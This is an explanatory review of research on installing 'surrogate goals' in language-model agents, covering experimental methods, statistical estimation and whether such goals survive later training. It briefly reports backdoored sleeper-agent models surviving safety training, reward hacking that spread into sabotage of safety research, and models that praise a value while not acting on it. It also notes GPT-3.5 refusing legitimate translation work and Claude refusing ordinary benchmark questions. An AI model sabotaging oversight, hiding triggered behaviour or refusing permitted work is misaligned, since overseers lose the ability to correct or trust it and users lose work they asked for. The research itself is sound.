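A footnote in the paper gives a different formula, which uses the number of concessions instead of the number of refusals. In this example, it would keep 0.2 × 12/0.8 = 3 purchases, which is 27% of the remaining 11 answers. The error grows as the source becomes more lopsided. If GPT-4 had bought the entry 19 times out of 20, the printed formula would keep 5 purchases and 1 refusal, a rate of 83%. The footnote is probably a misprint, since an example in the main text ends with 2 concessions and 8 refusals, but anyone rebuilding the method would need the corrected formula.

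Even the correct formula can miss the target when few answers remain. With 19 purchases and 1 refusal, it calls for keeping a quarter of a purchase, which rounds to none, so the training data contain only the refusal. If GPT-4 always gave in and GPT-3.5 never did, every answer would be discarded and the scenario would drop out. Undersampling therefore leaves the least data for the scenarios where the two models disagree most. The researchers could have avoided this by sampling until they had enough answers of both kinds, but informal trials suggested that more data would not help much. They then discarded further answers so that every variant had the same amount of data.

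Giving more weight to the rarer answers during training would waste less data. Oesterheld and colleagues considered this arguably better, but OpenAI's service did not allow it.

### Training methods that could come next

Nobody seems to have published a later method for implementing surrogate goals, with or without reinforcement learning. But researchers have since developed related techniques for other purposes, and some of these techniques address the obstacles that Oesterheld and colleagues met.

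Variant A closely resembles consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a clean prompt with a version that adds misleading text, such as wording designed to get round the model's safety training. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer to the altered one. Variant A follows the same procedure, with the threat of rumours as the clean prompt and the threat to burn money as the altered one. The method requires answers from the model being trained, which rules out variants B and C.

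The two tasks differ in what the model has to learn. The model can resist misleading text by ignoring it. But if it ignored the content of ScamCo's threat, it would also give in to pointless threats, such as the one about pineapple pizzas, so the training data need to include pointless threats as well.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines the whole family of methods by a common objective, which is to minimize the average distance between a model's outputs, or its internal states, on related inputs. This objective is not enough for surrogate goals, because a model that refused both of ScamCo's threats or always bought the entry would also be perfectly consistent. The developer also has to hold the model to its original 20%, as variant A does by taking all its answers from the untrained model.

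Some versions compare internal states instead of answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two, one of which compares attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of the text influences the model's processing of another. A developer with full access to a model could try to make its internal state after reading about burnt money resemble its state after reading about rumours. This might produce something closer to a real aversion than imitating written answers does, but nobody has tested it.

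*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) offers a way round the problem with chain of thought. A "student" model writes an answer without some context, such as a set of instructions, that a "teacher" model has. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next word or word fragment closer to the teacher's. For a surrogate goal, the teacher's prompt could describe rumours while the student's described burnt money. If the student matched the teacher at every step, it would also concede at the same rate, and nobody would have to add up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning.

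This would require access to the models' probabilities. The distance measure also favours the teacher's likely answers and neglects its rarer ones. For David, the rarer answer is to buy the entry. A student that could not match the teacher exactly might therefore stop buying it altogether, and ScamCo would go back to threatening rumours.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, could target the concession rate directly. The developer would have to base the scores on a batch of answers, because scoring each answer separately as right or wrong would give the highest average score to a model that always bought the entry or never did. If the model bought the entry in 8 of 20 answers, the developer would reward refusals until the rate fell to 20%, and would reward purchases if it fell further. This method needs only samples, so it would also work with chain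 of thought, but it would take many samples per scenario to estimate the rate accurately.

### Where the goal resides

The four methods put the surrogate goal in different places, which affects what Alice would have to inspect before she trusted it.

If the surrogate goal is written in a single prompt, Alice could quickly read it and see that Bob wants his agent to treat burnt money like advertisements. But she could not tell from the prompt how closely the model follows it, so she would also have to test the model.

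In the three-step method, the goal exists only in the code and the first two prompts, so no model in the system has an aversion to burnt money. If asked directly, the responding model would presumably answer that a threat to burn money is pointless, as its prompt instructs. Only the system as a whole behaves as if it had a surrogate goal, so it is closer to a concession-equivalent policy than to a goal in the strict sense.

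Alice would have to check that every message passes through the detector, that the translator keeps the amounts equal, and that translated threats reach the same model and prompt as real ones. She would not have to know how often that model gives in, because it would give in to both kinds of threat at the same rate, apart from errors by the detector or translator. Bob could therefore show her the detector and translator but keep his standard prompt secret, so that she could not use it to find the largest demand his agent would accept. But then she could not check whether he had made the agent tougher towards all threats.

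She would also need proof that Bob runs the code he has shown her and will not replace it before she makes her threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives subagents bound to auditable instructions as an example of a credible commitment that future AI systems might make. Translation code would suit this because an auditor can read most of it.

With end-to-end fine-tuning in variants A and B, the goal is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in any text. Bob cannot remove it by deleting a prompt, but it might not survive further training. Alice cannot read the goal from the weights, so she must test for it. To distinguish a concession rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, she would need about 350 answers to each kind of threat, and she would have to repeat the test for other scenarios. Watching the agent at work would not help, since a well-designed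 surrogate goal leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

The agent's reasoning could also mislead her. A model trained on variant A may respond to a threat to burn money by discussing rumours, because its training answers did. It may have learned to treat burnt money as a harm, or to misread one threat as another. Either would produce the same concession rate in scenarios that resemble its training data, but a model that misreads the threat could fail when the context doesn't suggest another threat to mistake it for.

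Alice could ask the agent how it would respond to each threat. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way to make such answers more informative by using reinforcement learning to reward a model when its stated rules correctly predict its behaviour. Alice would still have to trust that Bob had trained his agent this way and had not just taught it what to tell her. The method can also change the agent's behaviour to match its stated rules. An agent that claimed to treat both threats equally might come to do so but concede at a different rate than before, and Bob would have to measure that rate again.

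## What the money-burning experiment found

Oesterheld and colleagues tested their four methods and found that the single prompt did much worse than the others. With fine-tuning or the three-step method, models gave in to threats to burn money about as often as they had given in to ordinary threats before the method was applied. The three-step method also changed the models' other behaviour least, so it performed best overall.

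The paper appeared in April 2026, but its experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, including the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and says that, in its informal experience, they mostly reason poorly about the concept. This observation is weak evidence about how a repeat would turn out, because an agent can treat burnt money like negative advertisements without understanding why this helps Bob.

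### The scenarios

GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios from a list of 24 topics, which ranged from shoplifting and infidelity to trade wars and military coups. In one of the examples it had to imitate, an airline demands that Miami International Airport cut its landing fees by $30,000.

| Version | What the airline threatens to do | Cost to the airline | Harm to the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks | $100,000 | $6.5 million |
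| Surrogate | Burn its own money | $100,000 | None |
| Pointless | Cut up pineapples and not use them | $100,000 | None |

The cancellation would cost the airport more than 200 times as much as the concession, so the airport should give in even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the airline will follow through. The airline also has a history of keeping its word. A sensible model would give in almost every time, and with a surrogate goal it should give in just as often when the airline threatens to burn money. Other threats are less one-sided, so the model would give in to them only some of the time, and with a surrogate goal it has to match that rate.

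The researchers labelled the scenarios by type. In 69, carrying out the default threat would be immoral as well as costly. Other labels mark especially credible threats, demands that the target do something immoral, and disputes between parties who will meet again. The researchers also wrote variations in which the threatener is calm, aggressive, subtle or blunt, or argues that the target ought to care about burnt money. They left these out of the reported results, so it is unknown whether a persuasive or angry threatener would disrupt the balance between the two kinds of threat.

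The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario for each model, method and version of the threat, and dropped a scenario if repeated refusals left them with fewer than 20. They could test the single prompt and the three-step method on all 101 scenarios, but they could test the fine-tuned models on only 32 and the fine-tuned translator on only 30, because the other scenarios were used for training.

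### Estimating the error from 20 answers

The main score is the average squared difference between how often a model concedes to default threats before the change and how often it concedes to surrogate threats afterwards. The researchers can only estimate these rates from samples, and the obvious method gives a misleading result.

Suppose a model gives in to a default threat in 10 of 20 answers and, after the change, gives in to the surrogate threat in 14 of 20. The observed rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the squared difference is 0.04. On average, this method overestimates the squared difference between the underlying rates, because two samples of 20 usually differ somewhat even when those rates are identical.

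Let X̄ and Ȳ be the two observed rates, and *p*_X and *p*_Y the true ones. The average of a squared random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Since the two samples are independent, their variances add up:

E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (*p*_X − *p*_Y)² + Var(X̄) + Var(Ȳ).

The researchers want the first term on the right, so they have to subtract the other two. With *n* answers that are each either "give in" or "refuse", X̄(1 − X̄)/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of Var(X̄), which means that it is correct on average. The corrected estimate is therefore

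(X̄ − Ȳ)² − X̄(1 − X̄)/(*n* − 1) − Ȳ(1 − Ȳ)/(*n* − 1).

The next table applies it to four possible results.

| Gave in to default threat | Gave in to surrogate threat | Squared difference | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.026 |
| 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.160 | 0.021 | 0.139 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

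Without the correction, even a perfect method would look poor. If both true rates were 50%, the uncorrected figure would average 0.025, as though the method were off by 16 percentage points.

A true squared difference can't be negative, but its estimate can be when two samples happen to match more closely than expected by chance. These negative values must stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. A negative average over all the scenarios means that the experiment found no sign of an error, though there could still be one.

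Oesterheld and colleagues chose squared differences only because they know of no way to construct a similarly unbiased estimate of the absolute difference. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A method that is off by three percentage points in every scenario scores about 0.001, and so does one that is off by ten percentage points in a tenth of the scenarios and exact in the rest.

### Responses to threats

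The table summarises the results for all measures. The percentage points in the money-burning row are approximate, because the researchers calculated them as the square root of the average squared change.

| Measure | Single prompt | Three-step method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the original rate on surrogate threats | Much worse than the others | Close second | Best |
| Leaving responses to default threats alone | Poor | No detectable change | No detectable change |
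| Not giving in more often to pointless threats | Varies by model | Good | Generally good |
| Change when money burns without a threat | Just over 5 points, or more than 10 without a chain of thought | 1 to 5 points | About 9 points |
| Knowledge, mathematics and programming tests | Large drops for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Truthfulness test | Drops for a few models | No harm found | No harm found |

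In the three-step method, a default threat should reach the responding model unaltered, under the same prompt as before, so the model's concession rate can change only if the detector mistakes the threat for a threat to burn money. Fine-tuning offers no such guarantee, so its result on default threats is more informative. It suggests that GPT-3.5 learned a new response to threats to burn money without losing its old response to default threats, at least in scenarios much like those in its training data.

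The fine-tuned models' refusals of pointless threats are less surprising, since their training data paired such threats only with refusals.

The single prompt's effect on default threats is a more serious failure than it may appear in the table. If Bob used this prompt, his agent could handle real threats differently even when Alice has never heard of the surrogate goal. He would then lose one of the main attractions of surrogate goals, which is that he does not need to decide how tough his agent should be.

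GPT-3.5 also had trouble with the three-step method. It often refused to translate surrogate threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers greyed out these results in their charts and don't explain the refusals. One possible cause is safety training, because the translator has to compose a new threat against someone, and in about two-thirds of the scenarios that threat should involve something immoral. A newer model might refuse for the same reason, even if it is far better at the task.

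An experimenter can drop a scenario when the translator refuses, but Bob's agent still has to answer Alice. Suppose the code then passes her original words to the responding model, which ignores threats to burn money. If the translator works 54% of the time, as it did for GPT-3.5, an agent that gives in to 70% of advertisement threats will give in to only 38% of threats to burn money. The surrogate threat would be worth $14 to Alice, compared with $110 for the default threat. Bob needs a translator that almost never refuses, which he could get, for example, by fine-tuning a model for translation.

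### What happens when nobody makes a threat

An agent with a surrogate goal should not try to prevent every burning of money. To test this, the researchers built a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is using that risk as leverage. In 266 of them, someone plans to burn the money on purpose, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and checked whether they met the instructions. Performance art appears in 72% of the deliberate burnings and eccentric rich people in 55%, while the accidents mostly involve businesses and buildings. Some scenarios use the word "threat" to mean a danger, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

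In each scenario, the model chooses between an action that protects the money and one that does not. Protecting it is sometimes sensible because a fire can do other damage, so the researchers measured how much the surrogate goal changed the model's choices. Under the single prompt without a chain of thought, the change was more than ten points, which the researchers considered unacceptable for most purposes.

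Oesterheld and colleagues' figure of about 9% for fine-tuning comes from fine-tuned models that also had the surrogate-goal prompt in their input. In the threat scenarios, only variant C used that prompt. Some or all of the change may therefore come from the prompt, which altered behaviour by more than five points even in models without fine-tuning. The training data also contained no examples of harmless fires, so a developer could try adding some, paired with the model's original answers.

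For the three-step method, even a change of a few percentage points may be partly noise. If the researchers again collected 20 answers per scenario, and the models chose each action half the time, chance alone could produce an average squared change of 0.002, which corresponds to a change of about four percentage points. The noise would be lower if the models nearly always chose the same action.

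The average could also hide a larger change in the scenarios that most resemble surrogate threats. Accidents, such as electrical fires, make up 78% of the set, and a model is less likely to mistake them for extortion than it is to mistake a deliberate burning, such as an artist announcing that he will burn his savings. If an overall change of five points came entirely from the deliberate burnings, the change in those scenarios would be about 11 points. The squared score also doesn't show whether the models became more or less protective of the money, and only greater protectiveness would suggest that the surrogate goal was affecting ordinary decisions.

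### General abilities and opinions

A surrogate goal could also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers tested this with ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ten from each of 35 categories in MATH, a set of competition problems. They also used all 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

Claude 3 Opus did much worse on these tests with the single prompt, while GPT-4, a model of similar ability, did not. A quick look at Claude's answers suggested that it was mostly refusing more questions, which the scoring counted as errors. The single prompt also drastically increased GPT-4's refusals when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements about its values and wishes. Reading a long passage about coercion before an innocent question may have made both models cautious. If so, the damage came from how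 the goal was written rather than the goal itself.

With the three-step method, only a false alarm by the detector can affect the answer to an ordinary question, so the benchmarks for this method mainly test the detector. The method requires an extra call to the model for every question.

For fine-tuning, the benchmarks test more, but they would not detect a small loss of ability. If the runs with and without the surrogate goal were independent, a model that solved about half the HumanEval problems could appear to lose up to 11 points by chance. The margin for the MMLU sample is about six points. The true margins are probably smaller because each model answered the same questions in both runs.

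The evidence on opinions is more limited. The researchers chose 22 personas from a collection of model-written statements, including psychopathy, narcissism, a desire for power and a willingness to defer to experts. They sampled 100 statements for each but kept only those that every combination of model and method had answered. That left 197 of 2,200 statements, of which 45 were about deference to experts, two about narcissism and none about a desire for wealth. On these statements, no method changed the models' views much, and the three-step method left them unaffected. But a single refusal was enough to exclude a statement, so the remaining ones are probably the least sensitive.

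The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, used 654 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its results are also evidence against the single prompt, but only for a few models.

### Whether the single prompt had a fair chance

The standard prompt, which sets the models' default behaviour, may have made the single prompt less effective. The standard prompt tells the model never to give in to harmless threats, and one of its examples, a threat to waste resources, describes burning money almost exactly.

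The surrogate-goal prompt opens with a notice that it takes priority and repeats this before its examples, so a model that fully obeyed it would have no conflict to resolve. But the standard prompt comes afterwards and puts "never" in capital letters, and the models may have given too little weight to a notice several hundred words earlier.

In the other methods, the conflict was weaker or training helped the model handle it. In the three-step method, the responding model sees only the translated threat. Fine-tuning variants A and B kept the standard prompt with no notice overriding it, but the model was trained on dozens of scenarios in which the correct response to a threat to burn money was sometimes to give in.

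This kind of handicap would make models give in too rarely to surrogate threats. It can't explain why the single prompt also changed their responses to default threats, since both sets of instructions tell the model to treat those as usual. The explanation of surrogate goals or the long list of examples must have caused that change. So the handicap probably exaggerates the single prompt's failure but doesn't explain all of it.

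A researcher could measure the handicap by removing the example about wasted resources, or by adding an exception for burnt money next to it. The standard prompt contains such rules to keep models from giving in to pointless threats, so removing the example might lead some models to do so again. Newer models may also handle conflicting instructions better, so the large gap between the single prompt and the three-step method most needs replicating.

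### Comparing fine-tuning with the other methods

Fine-tuning did slightly better than the three-step method, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that both beat the single prompt. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which had refused many translations. Except in tests with the fine-tuned translator, the comparison is therefore between a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and other models running the three-step code.

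The score compares each model with its own default behaviour, and some defaults are easier to match than others. If a model gives in to nearly every threat in some scenarios and nearly none in the rest, the correct response is clear each time. Rates such as 40% in one scenario and 60% in the next are harder to reproduce. The fine-tuning test was also easier in one respect, because its 32 scenarios came from the same collection as the training data and used the same phrases about burning money.

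Run D used immoral threats for training and the others for testing, to measure how well training carries over to different threats. The researchers' discussion of the results does not mention how this model did, so we cannot tell from it whether fine-tuning generalises.

Among the fine-tuned models, variant A, trained on GPT-3.5's own answers, did better across the measures than variant B, trained on GPT-4's answers. This is convenient for developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to copy. Developers often improve a model by training it on the output of a better one, but here the aim is to preserve the model's existing decisions, and GPT-4's superior reasoning is of little use if it leads to different ones.

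Variant B's poorer result may also be due to a coding error. The formula for discarding GPT-4's surplus answers appears to contain a misprint. If the code had the same mistake, variant B learned the wrong concession rates, and its result would not be evidence of whose reasoning makes better training data. The variants also used different sets of 32 test scenarios, so some of the difference may be luck.

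### Errors too small to see

If Bob's agent gives in to 67% of surrogate threats instead of 70%, it deflects no threats, because the surrogate threat is worth $101 to Alice, less than the $110 the default threat is worth. Yet the squared error is only 0.0009, which would count as an excellent result in the experiment.

The experiment could not reliably have detected such an error. Even if a method matched every concession rate exactly, its estimated score would vary by chance. If all the rates were 50%, the noisiest case, the 95% range with 20 answers per rate and 101 scenarios would be about 0.007 in either direction. A real error of eight percentage points in every scenario would raise the average score by no more than that. With the 32 scenarios for fine-tuned models, the range is 0.012, which corresponds to an error of 11 points. These are upper limits, because rates near 0% or 100% would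 reduce the noise.

In the noisiest case, the researchers would need about 150 answers per rate in each of the 101 scenarios to bring the range down to 0.0009. Without collecting more answers, they could average the signed differences, as they already do for pointless threats. With 101 scenarios, this average would be accurate to about three points and would show whether models tend to give in too rarely to threats to burn money. It would miss errors that cancel out, so they should report it alongside the squared score.

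How the errors are distributed across scenarios also matters. If an agent is three points too reluctant in every scenario, Alice never has a reason to switch. If another agent is ten points too reluctant in one scenario out of ten and exact in the other nine, a small extra incentive would deflect her threats in those nine. Both agents score about 0.001, but the second is much more useful to Bob.

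These limitations don't undermine the finding that the single prompt performs badly, since only large errors show up in the results. But a method that scores well may still have smaller errors. Fine-tuning and the three-step method came close enough that a developer could plausibly correct the remaining error by making the agent respond slightly more strongly to surrogate threats, though the experiment doesn't establish how large that correction should be.

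### A threatener who can choose

In every scenario, the threat is already fixed when the model reads it. No threatener compares the two threats, learns how the agent responds, or tries a different demand. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent treats the two threats alike, but not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one.

An adaptive threatener could also look for gaps in the definition of the surrogate threat. The detector accepts only literal banknotes that belong to the threatener. When instructing GPT-4 to write the scenarios, the researchers gave examples of pointless threats, including moving money to an abandoned account and folding it into paper aeroplanes. These can cost the threatener as much as burning the money, but the agent is supposed to ignore them. An AI system making threats over the internet could send money to an abandoned account much more easily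 than it could burn cash and prove it had done so. A practical surrogate goal for such systems would need to be based on a different event, and the developer would have to test again whether models recognise it reliably.

The models also only read a finished story and recommended one of two actions to the person in it. An agent running David's restaurant would have access to his bank account and a record of earlier dealings with ScamCo, and it could reply, stall or ask for proof. It might concede at quite different rates from the same model advising a hypothetical restaurant owner. Even if it treated the two kinds of threat equally at first, it might come to treat them differently over a long exchange.

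Oesterheld and colleagues regard longer interactions and additional players as mostly technical problems that more training data could help solve. They see a deeper difficulty when a surrogate threat has no obvious counterpart. Suppose Alice's advertisements would also hurt Carol, who supplies Bob's shop. Carol might then help Bob resist, or press him to give in. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, Carol has no reason to get involved, so Bob's agent must respond as if Carol were reacting to the advertisements. To label the correct response for training, a developer must first decide what Carol would have done.

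Richer responses cause a similar problem. Bob could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, which might cost him $80 and prevent half the damage, but he can't buy anything that would undo half the loss when money is burned. The agent might spend $80 on something equally wasteful, accept a smaller demand or treat the threat as half as serious, and these choices would give Alice different incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this with research on fairness in machine learning, where a model should treat similar applicants from different groups alike but it is often unclear which applicants count as similar. They hope each field can use methods from the other. The problems differ, however, because a fair hiring model usually has to balance equal treatment against accuracy, while an agent with a surrogate goal is judged against its own earlier behaviour.

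## Whether a trained-in surrogate goal survives further training

Developers usually keep modifying a model after they first train it. Bob might fine-tune his agent on his shop's correspondence, and the company that supplies the underlying model might train it to write better code or refuse dangerous requests. Any of these training runs could change a surrogate goal stored in the model's weights.

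Nobody seems to have tested whether a surrogate goal survives further training. Oesterheld and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models without training them any further, and they knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports early work on whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, but no test of persistence. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on other trained behaviours, such as concern for animals or a preference for rules over profit.

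### How much drift Bob can tolerate

A surrogate goal can fail if further training weakens it even slightly, whereas most trained values can weaken a little and still work. If training lowers the agent's concession rate for burnt money from 72% to 69%, while its rate for advertisements stays at 70%, Alice goes back to advertisements.

Further training has to preserve the relation between the rates at which the agent gives in to advertisement threats and to threats to burn money. The arrangement can therefore fail even if the agent's response to burnt money doesn't change. If training on polite customer service makes the agent more accommodating, it might give in to 75% of advertisement threats, and Alice would again prefer to make those threats. If training makes the agent tougher on advertisement threats alone, the surrogate goal may attract extra threats, as it could under a deadline.

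### Rare threats can leave the goal exposed or protected

Ordinary training data contain almost no threats to burn money. If some unrelated change weakens the agent's response to these threats, there will be almost no later examples to restore it.

Some training would also push directly against the goal. Many models give in to pointless threats, and a developer could reasonably fix this with examples in which an agent ignores harmless threats. These could easily include a threat to burn one's own money, so a developer unaware of the surrogate goal might remove it while correcting a real fault. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that this would be easy, since developers can create training data against any well-defined, easily noticed behaviour.

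But the rarity of these threats could also protect the goal, because training that never elicits a behaviour may leave it intact. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and the behaviour outlasted standard safety training. Developers sometimes rely on such triggers, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) mentions behaviours that they tie to a password or to a key that identifies the model.

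A threat to burn money only loosely resembles such a trigger, because Bob's agent has to recognise a threat in any wording and respond at a particular rate, whereas a password is a fixed string with a fixed response. Training can also change behaviours that its examples never mention. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* cites work by Qi and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research.

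### A value that faded under unrelated training

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured how well a trained value survived later fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 invented reports that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. The table shows both copies' scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

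| Trained on | Before unrelated training | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Difference in percentage points | 36.4 | 6.2 | 0.5 |

The first 2,500 examples removed 83% of the difference, and the difference remaining after 5,000 was not statistically significant. If a surrogate goal also faded by 83%, a 70% concession rate for burnt money would fall to about 12%. Alice would then lose $64 on average by making the surrogate threat.

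The comparison between the two training methods is less informative, because the reports contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers. The second row also shows a rise, although none of the later data concerned animals. Part of the score seems to reflect how well a model answers questions in general, so changes in the score only partly reflect changes in values. An experiment on surrogate goals would face a similar problem, since unrelated training could change how an agent responds to every kind of threat.

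Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival under later fine-tuning among their contributions, but these figures contradict that claim. They did find that a gain in compassion towards humans survived. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the models' compassion towards animals, while reinforcement learning with scores from an AI system did not.

They also report that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added documents about well-behaved AI systems at an earlier stage, found effects that lasted through later fine-tuning. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their own documents to models that could already follow instructions. This explanation is doubtful, since one of their experiments started from a model without instruction training and its compassion still fell. If order does matter, a surrogate goal is less likely to survive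 further training when a developer adds it to a finished commercial model, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

### A small share of contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later data conflict with a trained motivation in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A crew could be the right choice under a charter of fair-allocation rules or the cheapest choice.

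The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After some general instruction training, they gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The model then followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When they replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter in 13% of such cases. The drop was smaller in the reverse experiment, where a model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time, and 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

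Training on ordinary threats would resemble training on the 8,192 examples that fit both motivations. An agent that cares only about real harm and an agent that also cares about burnt money should respond to negative advertisements in the same way, so this training gives the agent no reason to drop the surrogate goal. The 90% result suggests that the goal could survive such training. The 13% result suggests that it might not survive if a developer adds a few examples of an agent ignoring threats to burn money.

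The analogy is limited because Baines and colleagues placed the contrary examples in the training that taught the task, not in a later run. The charter motivation also came from documents, whereas a developer would probably install a surrogate goal by training directly on responses to threats. Most of the study's results come from a single training run per condition.

In a separate experiment, they invented a dialect of the programming language Python, trained models on documents about its rules, and then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only half of those rules. After fine-tuning, models of every size followed the other half less often. So further training can weaken a behaviour even if no example contradicts it, at least when the examples concern something closely related.

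Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning, the documents raised charter choices by 34% when followed by training on supervised examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues describe other findings as mixed. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some effects of training on documents about a model's principles persisted through reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason.

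### Why asking the agent is a poor check

The two charter-trained models, one with the 2% of contrary examples and one without, gave equally accurate answers about the charter's clauses and expressed a preference for rules over profit at similar rates. But one followed the charter about seven times as often as the other.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, hoping that models which later learned to reward hack would not become misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned. After an update, Bob's agent might likewise still say that burnt money matters as much as advertisements, but no longer act on it.

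Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later learning when they add a new association but do not easily override an old one. This may be a reason to choose a surrogate event other than burning money, which models already associate with waste, protest and eccentric art. A threat to burn money also looks harmless. Baumann's platinum sphere has no such associations to override. Nobody has tested whether a surrogate goal about an unfamiliar object lasts longer, and the object would still have to be something Alice could credibly threaten to make.

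Some features of a model do survive further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding one makes the model express the trait more strongly. Directions taken from early versions of OLMo-3-7B still had this effect on the finished model, after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. But the researchers added the directions themselves, so the result does not show that a model will keep acting on a goal on its own.

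How a developer installs a goal may also affect how long it lasts. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained models to imitate a character and then trained them further on text in which they reflected on that character. The researchers began conversations with an out-of-character reply and measured whether the next reply returned to the character. Three models scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 with the reflective text, and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 without it. These scores measure resistance to pressure within a conversation, not to further training. The models were also small, with between four and eight billion parameters according to *a list of research directions in character training*. Even so, reflective text about why Bob's agent cares about burnt money would be easy to add to its training.

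### Protecting the goal during later training

A developer who knows about the surrogate goal can try to preserve it. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared several methods for the related task of teaching a model something new without spoiling its behaviour elsewhere.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it well behaved on all other subjects. In the other, they taught a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user proposed an answer in the training examples, the answer was correct, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. To counter this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities.

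| Method | What it does | Medical advice | Agreement with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the protective examples to the new training data | Slightly worse behaviour on other subjects | Not enough to prevent the problem |
| Mixing with extra weight | Makes the protective examples count for more | Better behaviour, but less learning of the new task | The same trade-off |
| KL penalty | Penalises departures from the earlier model's answers on the protective examples | One of the two best methods | Promising |
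| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect the protective examples | Behind the KL penalty | Best result, with wide error margins |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts the update to directions associated with earlier safety training | Worse than other methods | Poor |
| O-LoRA | Confines the new learning to a separate set of adjustments | Poor | Poor |

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, was the other leading method in the medical experiment. No method removed the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues show its size mainly in charts, and warn that even six training runs per method left wide margins of error in the Gemma experiment.

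Mixing may work better for a surrogate goal than it did here. The protective examples in these experiments were deliberately a poor match for the behaviour at risk, and Azarbal and colleagues found that examples mostly protect behaviour on similar topics. Bob's developer would have examples of the exact behaviour, because it could include the scenarios that installed the goal in every later training run.

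Still, a surrogate goal may be unusually hard to protect from training on pointless threats. Azarbal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy task in which a small model learned to name a colour from a position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. Once the model was perfect in every category, the researchers trained it on 180 examples that reversed the colours for positive emotions, using nine words with 20 positions each. Its accuracy in all the other categories fell to zero. Adding examples from another category helped, but negative emotions, the category most similar to positive emotions, recovered most slowly. Threats to burn money and threats to bake pineapple pizzas are similarly close, since they share the same scenario and differ only in which wasteful act is threatened.

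Balanced data may not be enough either. Baines and colleagues used data in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit, and the rest fitted both, but each trained motivation still weakened.

A KL penalty would keep the agent's answers to threats close to those of a saved copy. If *L* is the loss on the new task, *F*_old the saved copy and *F*_θ the model in training, the developer minimises

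*L*(θ) + β · KL(*F*_θ ‖ *F*_old),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over a set of threats. The number β sets how much the developer is willing to sacrifice on the new task.

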